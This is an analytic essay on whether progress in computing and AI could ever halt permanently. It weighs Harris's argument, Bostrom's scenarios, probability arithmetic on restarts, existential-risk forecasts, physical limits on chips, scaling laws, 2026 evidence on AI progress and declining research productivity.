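# Could progress in computing and AI stop permanently?

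## The argument and what a permanent halt would require

Computers have grown more powerful in every decade since the 1940s. Engineers have made chips faster and cheaper, and programmers have found methods that get more out of the same chip. Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, has drawn on both. Philosophers, economists and professional forecasters who study humanity's long-term future ask whether this progress could ever stop permanently. The question matters because, if nothing can stop it permanently, people seem bound to build machines more capable than themselves eventually, however slowly they work.

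### Harris's two doors

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a short version of this argument in a talk at TEDSummit in June 2016. He asked the audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, according to TED's transcript, "Our computer hardware and software just stops getting better for some reason." Behind the second, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than humans and begin to improve themselves.

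Harris argued that only something that destroyed civilisation as we know it could stop people from improving their technology "permanently, generation after generation". His examples were a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic and an asteroid impact. He said such an event would be, almost by definition, the worst thing ever to happen in human history.

In the spoken talk, the first door requires only that computer hardware and software stop improving. A world that went on breeding better crops and finding new medicines, but never again built a better computer, would meet this condition, and it need not have lost its civilisation. The shortened text of the talk, *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (Harris, 2016), keeps the list of disasters but drops the sentence about hardware and software, so a reader could easily take the first door to mean the end of all technological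 progress.

Stripped of the doors, the argument has three premises:

1. People will go on improving intelligent machines if they are able to.
2. Only something that destroys civilisation could prevent this generation after generation.
3. Continued improvement ends in machines smarter than people.

Harris made three assumptions of his own, which Davey (2016) lists in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, written for the Future of Life Institute. He assumed that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their machines, and that people are not at or near the peak of intelligence. The second assumption combines premises 1 and 2, and the other two support premise 3.

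Harris based premise 1 on the value of intelligence. People want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer and to understand their economies and their climate, so they will build whatever helps, and he saw "no brake to pull". *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that societies could not protect themselves by forbidding dangerous technology. He thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together that only an end to all technological progress would suppress the harmful ones, and he found it hard to imagine industrial civilisation accepting that. He expected military secrecy about science to fail within perhaps five years. Clancy replies that delaying the right technology by a few years could be very valuable now, if AI is about to transform society. That is a fair answer on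 policy, but it doesn't support the first door, which requires a permanent halt.

Harris's two options cover all the possibilities only if "stop" means "stop permanently". A treaty that froze AI research for fifty years and then lapsed would only delay the second option, continued progress. Harris accepted this, telling the audience that the rate of progress does not matter because any progress is enough.

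Premise 2 looks the easiest to challenge. Computers could stop improving because chips reach physical limits, research becomes too expensive, or governments agree on a ban and keep to it. Each of these could happen while leaving cities and hospitals standing, and none is on Harris's list of causes. If any of them can be permanent, premise 2 is false, and so is the claim that a permanent stop is the worst event in history by definition. Premise 3 also has a gap, because improvements that keep shrinking can continue forever without passing a given level.

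### Halts, plateaus, pauses and collapses

Ordinary words like "stop" and "collapse" blur several different outcomes, so it helps to fix a few terms.

A *halt* is a worldwide stop, of any length, to improvement in both computer hardware and AI software. It would not be a halt if every chipmaker stopped shrinking transistors but programmers still found ways to train more capable systems on the old chips, or if one country stopped and its rivals carried on. A *permanent halt* is one that no later generation, in any country, ever ends.

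A *plateau* is a halt in which people keep and use the technology they have but no longer improve it. For example, factories in 2300 might still make the chip designs of 2026, and offices might still run the AI models of 2026. A *pause* is a halt or slowdown that ends, such as a ten-year moratorium that governments decline to renew. A *collapse* is a large and lasting loss of industry, institutions and technical ability that some people survive. After a nuclear war, for instance, the survivors could be living by farming, with nobody able to make a transistor. A *recovery* occurs if their descendants regain the old technical level.

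*Advanced AI* here refers to what Harris called machines smarter than we are, meaning AI systems more capable than people at most intellectual work, including improving AI. A program would not qualify just for beating every human at chess, but it would if it could take over most office and laboratory jobs, including those at AI companies.

Under these definitions, if civilisation fell, lay in ruins for a thousand years, and then recovered and built better computers than before, that would count as a pause. The word would be grotesque to anyone living through it, but Harris's argument concerns where history ends up, which a thousand-year dark age would delay but not change.

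### Bostrom's four futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined many of the same questions before Harris gave his talk. His paper *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts the long-run possibilities into four families. In *extinction*, the human species dies out and leaves nothing in its place. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. In *plateau*, technology levels off, either near its current level or somewhat higher, and stays there. In *posthumanity*, technological or economic development radically changes the human condition, possibly through machine intelligence.

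Harris's second door leads to posthumanity, or to extinction if the machines turn out badly. The first door leads to all the other outcomes, including the plateau, which involves no disaster. Harris overlooked this possibility. Bostrom considered it but thought it unlikely, because he doubted that technical barriers would block every route to further progress or that a worldwide decision to stop would hold for tens of thousands of years. His version of the plateau also covers technology as a whole, not just computing.

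These judgements rest on what Bostrom calls the *technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that any one generation's choices affect the order in which technologies are discovered more than which ones are eventually discovered. If funders neglect a technology for a century, instruments and general understanding still improve, until developing it takes only a tiny effort.

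Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or people might be able to develop some capability but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. For AI, the first possibility would undercut Harris's premise 3, and the second would undercut premise 1. One could also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met, by holding that development efforts will at some point stop altogether, for example because of a civilisation-ending disaster.

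Bostrom classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. His definition covers both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic curtailment" of its potential for desirable development. Recovery from such a catastrophe is impossible, so a collapse that humanity recovers from does not count, however many people it kills. Bostrom calls that kind of collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". It is less clear whether a plateau confined to computing would qualify as an existential catastrophe. That depends on how much of humanity's potential requires better computers than it already has.

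### The arithmetic of permanence

To call a halt permanent is a much stronger claim than to call it long. Let the *restart chance*, *p*, be the probability that progress resumes in a given century if it has not resumed before. If *p* is the same every century, a halt lasts at least *n* centuries with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Restart chance per century | Halt lasts 10 centuries | Halt lasts 100 centuries | Halt lasts 1,000 centuries |
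|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With a 10% chance of a restart per century, a halt has about one chance in three of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. Lowering this chance delays the restart but doesn't prevent it. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of a restart would have to stay at about 1 in 14,000 per century.

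That is a demanding requirement because *p* applies to the whole world, so a single country resuming progress would end the halt. If fifty societies survived a collapse, each with an independent 1% chance per century of starting again, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40% per century.

The restart chance could change over time. Survivors might lose the books and skills and find it harder to begin with each generation, or a ban might harden into custom. If *p*₁ is the restart chance in the first century, *p*₂ in the second, and so on, the probability that the halt never ends is the infinite product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… This product stays above zero only if no single restart chance is 100% and the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. If the restart chance falls towards zero too slowly, the sum is infinite and the probability of a permanent halt is zero.

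Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, the chance of a restart begins at 10% and halves every century. The chances add up to a finite sum, 20%, and the halt has about an 81% probability of lasting for ever. In the second, the chance also begins at 10%, but falls to half of that in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on. It still shrinks towards zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the halt is certain to end given unlimited time, though it has roughly a 24% probability of lasting beyond a million centuries. Bostrom makes the same mathematical point about recurrent collapse, which must end with probability one unless the chance of breaking out of the cycle converges to zero quickly enough.

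A halt could also become permanent if humanity died out before anyone restarted. If the chances of restart and extinction in each century of the halt stay constant at *p* and *q*, extinction comes first with probability *q*/(*p* + *q*). At *p* = 10% and *q* = 0.01%, that probability is only 0.1%. If the restart chance were also 0.01%, it would be 50%. So a restart chance above zero can still be too small to matter if it is no larger than the background risk of extinction.

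### A three-factor estimate

All this suggests a way to estimate how likely any given cause is to stop progress for good:

P(permanent halt from a cause) = P(event) × P(worldwide halt, given the event) × P(no restart, given the halt)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of war has a 1% chance of happening this century, that it would halt progress worldwide in 20% of cases, and that the halt would be permanent in 3% of those. The chance of a permanent halt from such a war is then 1% × 20% × 3% = 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. Extinction has to be counted separately because it would leave nobody to restart progress, so multiplying its probability by the second and third factors would make the estimate too low.

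Harris's talk runs the three factors together. He names a terrible event and treats its size as a substitute for the other two. Nuclear war, the first item on his list, illustrates the problem. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, thinks that such a war has become more likely in recent years. Yet in *The Precipice Revisited* he also recalls that he had not rated its existential risk higher because, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to human extinction, "nor a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". He expects the arsenals to grow, which could change that. Still, evidence about how likely the event is may be of little use in estimating how likely it is to be permanent, and vice versa.

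Errors in the formula's factors multiply. If each of the three invented figures could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the answer could lie anywhere from about 0.0002% to 0.16%. The answer also depends on the period it covers. For Harris's argument, the event has to happen before anyone builds advanced AI, since a later halt would come too late to prevent it. The sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time there is for a war or an asteroid to stop progress first.

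### Where the risk estimates come from

There is no record of permanent halts from which to calculate how often they happen. The two main sets of published estimates for large catastrophes both rely heavily on judgement.

One is a table in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his probabilities of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Wiblin, Koehler and Keiran Harris (2020) read the figures out to him in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. They range from one in a billion for exploding stars to one in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, with asteroids and comets at one in a million, nuclear war at one in a thousand and engineered pandemics at one in 30. The total is about one in six, assuming that people respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If humanity mostly ignored them, Ord would say one in three.

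Ord explained in the interview that the text of his book reports scientists' estimates where they exist. Astronomers, for example, put the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. But nobody knows how many people would survive such an impact, so the table gives his own subjective estimates. He deliberately keeps these separate from the science and does not claim that the evidence would compel a reader to share them. He reaches his 10% figure for AI by multiplying probabilities, as in the three-factor estimate. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

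His low figures for natural dangers have firmer support, which comes from the same formula that gives a halt's chance of surviving. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. This reasoning does not carry over well to permanent halts. MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that it applies most neatly to extinction and less so to a collapse without recovery. Humans spent nearly all of those 2,000 centuries without writing, let alone computers, so their survival is little evidence about whether industrial civilisation can come back.

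Ord asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude of his figures, since each could easily be 3 times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even that too confident, and half-jokingly suggests that a factor of 10 to 50 would be more accurate for some of them. This criticism seems right for the risks that have no track record, which make up most of the total. Ord's figures for risks other than AI combine to roughly 9%, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics and two catch-all entries for other and unforeseen human-made risks. His figures for nuclear war and an asteroid impact, which Harris named, add up to about 0.1%.

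The other set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, ran with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Some were specialists from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. According to Clancy, participants first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for a second debate. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each debate and again at the end.

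Accurate forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because few of the forecasters will be alive then, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. On some questions, they also paid participants for correctly predicting their peers' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. It also gives medians of 20% and 9% for a lesser catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other during months of argument.

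The specialists' figures call for particular caution. According to the discussion under the institute's announcement, about 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the specialists also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who already took the subject most seriously. A separate survey of the public raised doubts about the whole tournament, because people's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the questions asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less prone to this effect, though its size had surprised the organisers too.

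Neither Ord's table nor the tournament's headline figures measure the chance of a halt. A war that destroyed the world's few advanced chip factories might stop hardware from improving while killing far less than a tenth of humanity. And the largest entry in Ord's table is AI itself, a danger that comes from continued progress, Harris's second door. At best, these estimates supply the first of the three factors and the separate entry for extinction, but not how likely a halt is to follow a catastrophe or how likely it is to last.

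People disagree about how much weight these forecasts deserve even there. Clancy treats the tournament as the best feasible forecasting and thinks anyone who starts from other numbers must justify them. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are useless to governments. Both could be right, since the best available forecast may still be too poor to guide policy.

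The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The more accurate forecasters did not hold distinctive views on the long-run dangers, so the track record so far gives no reason to prefer the 1% estimate to the 6% one.

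## Technical limits on chips and algorithms

A plateau could begin simply because engineers and programmers had run out of improvements they were able to make to chips and AI software.

Hardware, at least, is bound to reach a limit eventually, because a given amount of matter and energy can do only so much calculation. Harris's argument depends on how high that limit is. If it is higher than advanced AI requires, people can build such AI, which is Harris's second door, before they reach the limit.

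### Smaller transistors

A chip calculates with transistors, which are switches that let electric current through or block it. Chipmakers have been shrinking them for about sixty years, and for most of that time the number on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law.

Until about 2005, shrinking transistors also let designers pack in more of them and run them faster without overheating the chip. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and to the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors had less capacitance and worked at lower voltages, so switching them took less energy.

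Then voltages stopped falling much, because heat always gives some electrons enough energy to leak through a transistor that is switched off. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor needs a voltage change of about 60 millivolts to cut this leakage tenfold, so cutting it by a factor of 100,000 takes 300 millivolts, before any margin for error. Today's chips run at roughly 700 millivolts. At much lower voltages, they would either leak badly or switch slowly.

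Transistors cannot shrink indefinitely, because the atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. By the mid-2000s, one insulating layer in the transistor was only about five atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. Chipmakers changed the insulator, then reshaped the transistor so that its control terminal wrapped around the channel carrying the current. These changes allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but more slowly than the product names suggest. On a "3-nanometre" chip, neighbouring transistors are more than 40 nanometres apart. Memory cells barely shrank between the "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre" generations of TSMC, the leading manufacturer.

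Designers can still stack transistors in layers. But each layer gives off heat that has to escape, so the energy used per operation matters more and more.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information. Erasure sets a bit that may be 0 or 1 to one fixed value, which lowers the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the memory by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the memory must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. At absolute temperature *T*, the minimum heat is *kT* ln 2 per erased bit, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature (about 300 kelvin).

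Nvidia's H100, a chip widely adopted by AI companies after its 2022 release, does about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the ratio falls to about 250,000.

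Ordinary chips cannot close even that gap. Their signals have to be much stronger than random thermal noise, and charging the wires between transistors takes a lot of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the minimum energy lost to switching, wiring and leakage in CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's chips. Its central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than the chips of the time. If efficiency doubled every two years, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years, and chipmakers have already achieved part of it.

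After that, better efficiency would require a different technology. One candidate is reversible computing. Landauer's rule sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, and Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle run every step reversibly and erase nothing. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary ones.

### The brain as proof of possibility

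The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible at that power. How much calculation the brain does is much less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. The methods he reviewed mostly gave figures between 10^13 and 10^17.

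| | Operations per joule | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| Human brain, if it does 10^15 per second | 5 × 10^13 | equivalent arithmetic |
| Estimated ceiling for CMOS chips | 4.7 × 10^15 | 4-bit arithmetic |
| Landauer limit at room temperature | 3.5 × 10^20 | erasing one bit |

A 4-bit operation does less computation than a 16-bit one, so these rows are only roughly comparable. If a 16-bit operation used 16 times as much energy, the CMOS ceiling would still be about six times the brain's figure in the table. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would do 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, and ordinary chips could never match its efficiency. They could still match its total output, because a data centre can draw millions of times more power than a brain.

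By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. If Carlsmith is roughly right, any remaining obstacle to human-level AI lies in the methods rather than the chips. The comparison somewhat favors the brain, because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain's design. The brain's existence also doesn't guarantee that people can find an equally good method, or that machines can go far beyond the brain.

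### Scaling laws and the supply of data

Most of today's leading AI systems begin as language models. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how researchers score these predictions. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. This average is the model's *loss*, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

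*Scaling laws* describe how the loss falls as developers use more compute, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. On that rule, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

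Loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest loss the formula allows, because part of the text is something no model of this kind could predict. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Using ten times as much of both takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. A further 100-fold increase in compute lowers it only to 1.75.

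So the formula describes improvement that could continue forever without passing a fixed level, which was the gap in premise 3 of Harris's argument. A shortage of data could limit improvement sooner. If developers never had more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would stay above 1.85 however large the model. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that developers would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. With that much data, the formula's limit is 1.73, which is close to the floor.

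Compute has more room to grow. In Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined whether electricity, chip manufacturing, data and signal delays between chips would limit AI training. They found that electricity and chip supply were the tightest constraints, but thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

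The floor in a scaling law applies only to one way of training on one body of text, so it does not set a limit on ability. A small fall in loss can also accompany a large change in what a model can do. Developers also train models further after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, for instance, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success, so it can learn things that nobody has written down.

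### Why hardware and software would both have to stall

Even if chip designs stopped improving, better algorithms could make AI systems much more capable by getting more out of the same compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated an overall rate of about 4.5-fold a year, after allowing for improvements outside pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and tests on a common scale, estimated about sixfold a year.

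At the slowest of these rates, ten years of algorithmic progress would be equivalent to a 33,000-fold increase in compute, even if chips did not improve. The rate may well not hold that long, but even a much lower one would keep progress going. If algorithms stopped improving but chips did not, developers could still improve their models through larger training runs, though scaling laws predict diminishing returns.

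However, progress in algorithms depends partly on growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to algorithms bring larger gains at larger amounts of compute. A prominent example is the transformer, the network design that replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale. If compute stopped growing, some of the software gains that people expect might not arrive.

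Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that progress through software alone would be slower if algorithmic gains depend on growth in compute. He guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months at the scale they currently use, so growth in compute contributes little to the measured gains. The companies have not published the data that would settle this. Even if chip designs stopped improving, the amount of compute could still grow, because factories could keep making more of the same chips.

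### The evidence from 2026

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026, its 12-person panel concluded that scaling was running into limits (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel found that new high-quality data was running short and that compute for the most advanced models cost too much. It expected the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

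The panel predicted a change in how people improve AI, not an end to improvement. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel thought the next five years would be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continued. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from the institute that also runs AI100, states that AI capability is not plateauing. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The same report gives some support to the panel's worry about data, since it finds that text written by AI is still not replacing human text in pretraining.

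Twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI released previously private measurements of its models' loss on a fixed set of text that they had not seen in training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks pretraining research could see a similar surge of advances as soon as 2027.

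METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. From scaling laws alone, one would expect the decline to slow, because each further multiplication of compute should lower the loss by less.

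In the years before 2026, pretraining loss hardly changed while AI capabilities kept improving, so the loss alone could have wrongly suggested a plateau. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration starting in April 2024, in the middle of that period. Over roughly the next two years, the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast as before. Developers had found that they could also improve models by using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

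It is less clear whether the speed of 2026 will last. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. OpenAI's explanation is fairly similar. The Free Press Journal reports that the company mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and automation only in part. If these explanations are right, the steep line on the graph may reflect a one-off catch-up. The measurement is also in doubt. The set of test text is small, a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison, and, according to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

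Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree not to lower loss past certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that companies under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better ways to train models. AI might therefore keep improving even if companies deliberately stopped lowering loss.

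Researchers disagree about why Anthropic's models have improved faster. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes a METR report that found them improving about twice as fast in 2026 on certain tasks. METR's researchers estimated that greater use of AI in research and development could explain about 80% of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI did. If so, the two companies went through the same one-time speedup at different times, and the industry as a whole did not speed up again.

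Even sceptics are arguing about the speed of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI's abilities in real workplaces fall far short of benchmark trends and are growing more slowly than forecasters expected. Slow growth would delay the smarter-than-human machines behind Harris's second door, but would not rule them out. None of the 2026 evidence points to a halt in progress, though a few years of data can hardly rule one out in later centuries.

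### Bostrom's test for difficulty

Progress might stop well below the physical ceiling if further improvement were too difficult for people. Bostrom argues that a long list of hard problems would not be enough to stop it permanently, because people would eventually finish the list if they could solve each problem in turn. Difficulty can explain a permanent plateau only if no route forward can be divided into feasible steps.

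Bostrom suggests that such an obstacle might exist if all the routes led through enormously complex systems that fail if any part is wrong, and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Writers on technology have proposed similar complexity barriers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms often backfire because they add complexity, which creates new ways for things to go wrong. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that one of them is working for the thieves. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had already run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom considers all of these arguments problematic, and adds that a barrier in one technology would not block the others.

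Lanier's worry fits hand-written software much better than it fits modern AI. A language model gets its abilities from training, not from code that developers write line by line. Training is a form of trial and error that makes billions of small adjustments to the network's parameters, in whatever direction lowers the error. The resulting network usually still works if someone deletes a fair number of its connections. Chips look more vulnerable, since a single mistake in a design with tens of billions of transistors can ruin it. But engineers simulate and test the parts of a chip separately, and they build in spares. The H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 of them switched on, so that a few faulty blocks do no harm.

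Bostrom's plateau covers technology as a whole, so it requires progress to stop in biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as computing. A halt in computing alone would require less, but it would be hard to sustain, because a drug or genetic technique that produced much cleverer researchers could restart progress in computing.

His test leaves open the possibility that people working by trial and error miss a feasible step because it brings no visible benefit when they try it. Davidson notes that scale-dependent algorithms can have little or even negative benefit in small experiments and help only in large ones. If the next important idea worked only with a million times more compute than anyone could afford, it would look like a failure in every test, and nobody would have a reason to pursue it. Progress would stop permanently only if every useful idea were hidden in this way and theorists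 could never predict which ones were worth the expense.

### A technical plateau lasting thousands of years

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines a similar outcome as a way for humanity to escape destruction by AI. In this outcome, called a *technical plateau*, researchers never work out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, because the science is too hard. Progress wouldn't have to stop permanently, since chips and AI could both keep improving as long as AI never became that dangerous.

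The philosophers raise three challenges to the idea that technical limits will stop progress before AI becomes dangerous. First, once AI systems are about as capable as people, developers can use them to improve AI, and each improvement may speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, human-level systems might already be dangerous if millions of them ran much of the economy and controlled weapons, so progress would have to stop earlier than most people imagine. Third, scaling laws and the new abilities that have appeared in larger models suggest that AI is well on its way to human-level generality.

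Some of these challenges are more relevant to a halt than others. The argument from large numbers is about how dangerous AI would be and gives no reason to expect progress to continue. Recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect continued progress, but Bostrom points out that researchers make the easiest improvements first. If the remaining problems became harder faster than the machines became more capable, self-improvement would gradually stop. The scaling evidence covers only a few years, so nobody can extend it over centuries with much confidence.

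Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because intelligence consists of many abilities that may not add up to one quantity. Bostrom's answer, which Cappelen and colleagues mention, is to imagine a mind with ordinary human thoughts that runs a trillion times faster. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argue that making language models larger will not enable them to plan, so human-level AI would need a fundamentally new design. Another objection is that there is too little human text to train future models and that models learn badly from text written by other models.

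Cappelen and colleagues respond that the objections about planning and data may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. This response is strong over their time frame of a few thousand years. If AI needs a new design, researchers would have to miss it for a hundred generations for progress to stay blocked that long. Even if they had only a 5% chance of finding it each century, the chance that nobody had found it after 3,000 years would be about 21%. People also learn to plan from far less text than today's models are trained on, so neither obstacle can be a law of nature.

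The response holds only if researchers keep looking. If each advance takes more effort than the last, the search could become too expensive to continue long before anyone has shown that it cannot succeed.

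## A slow end to progress from scarce ideas, money or researchers

Better chips have become far harder to invent. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If the number of researchers needed keeps rising, progress could gradually end, even without war or the closure of factories and universities, because nobody could find or afford enough researchers.

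### What the 18-fold figure measures

The four economists treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, which they call research productivity. Transistor counts grew by a steady 35% or so a year from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of about 6.8% a year.

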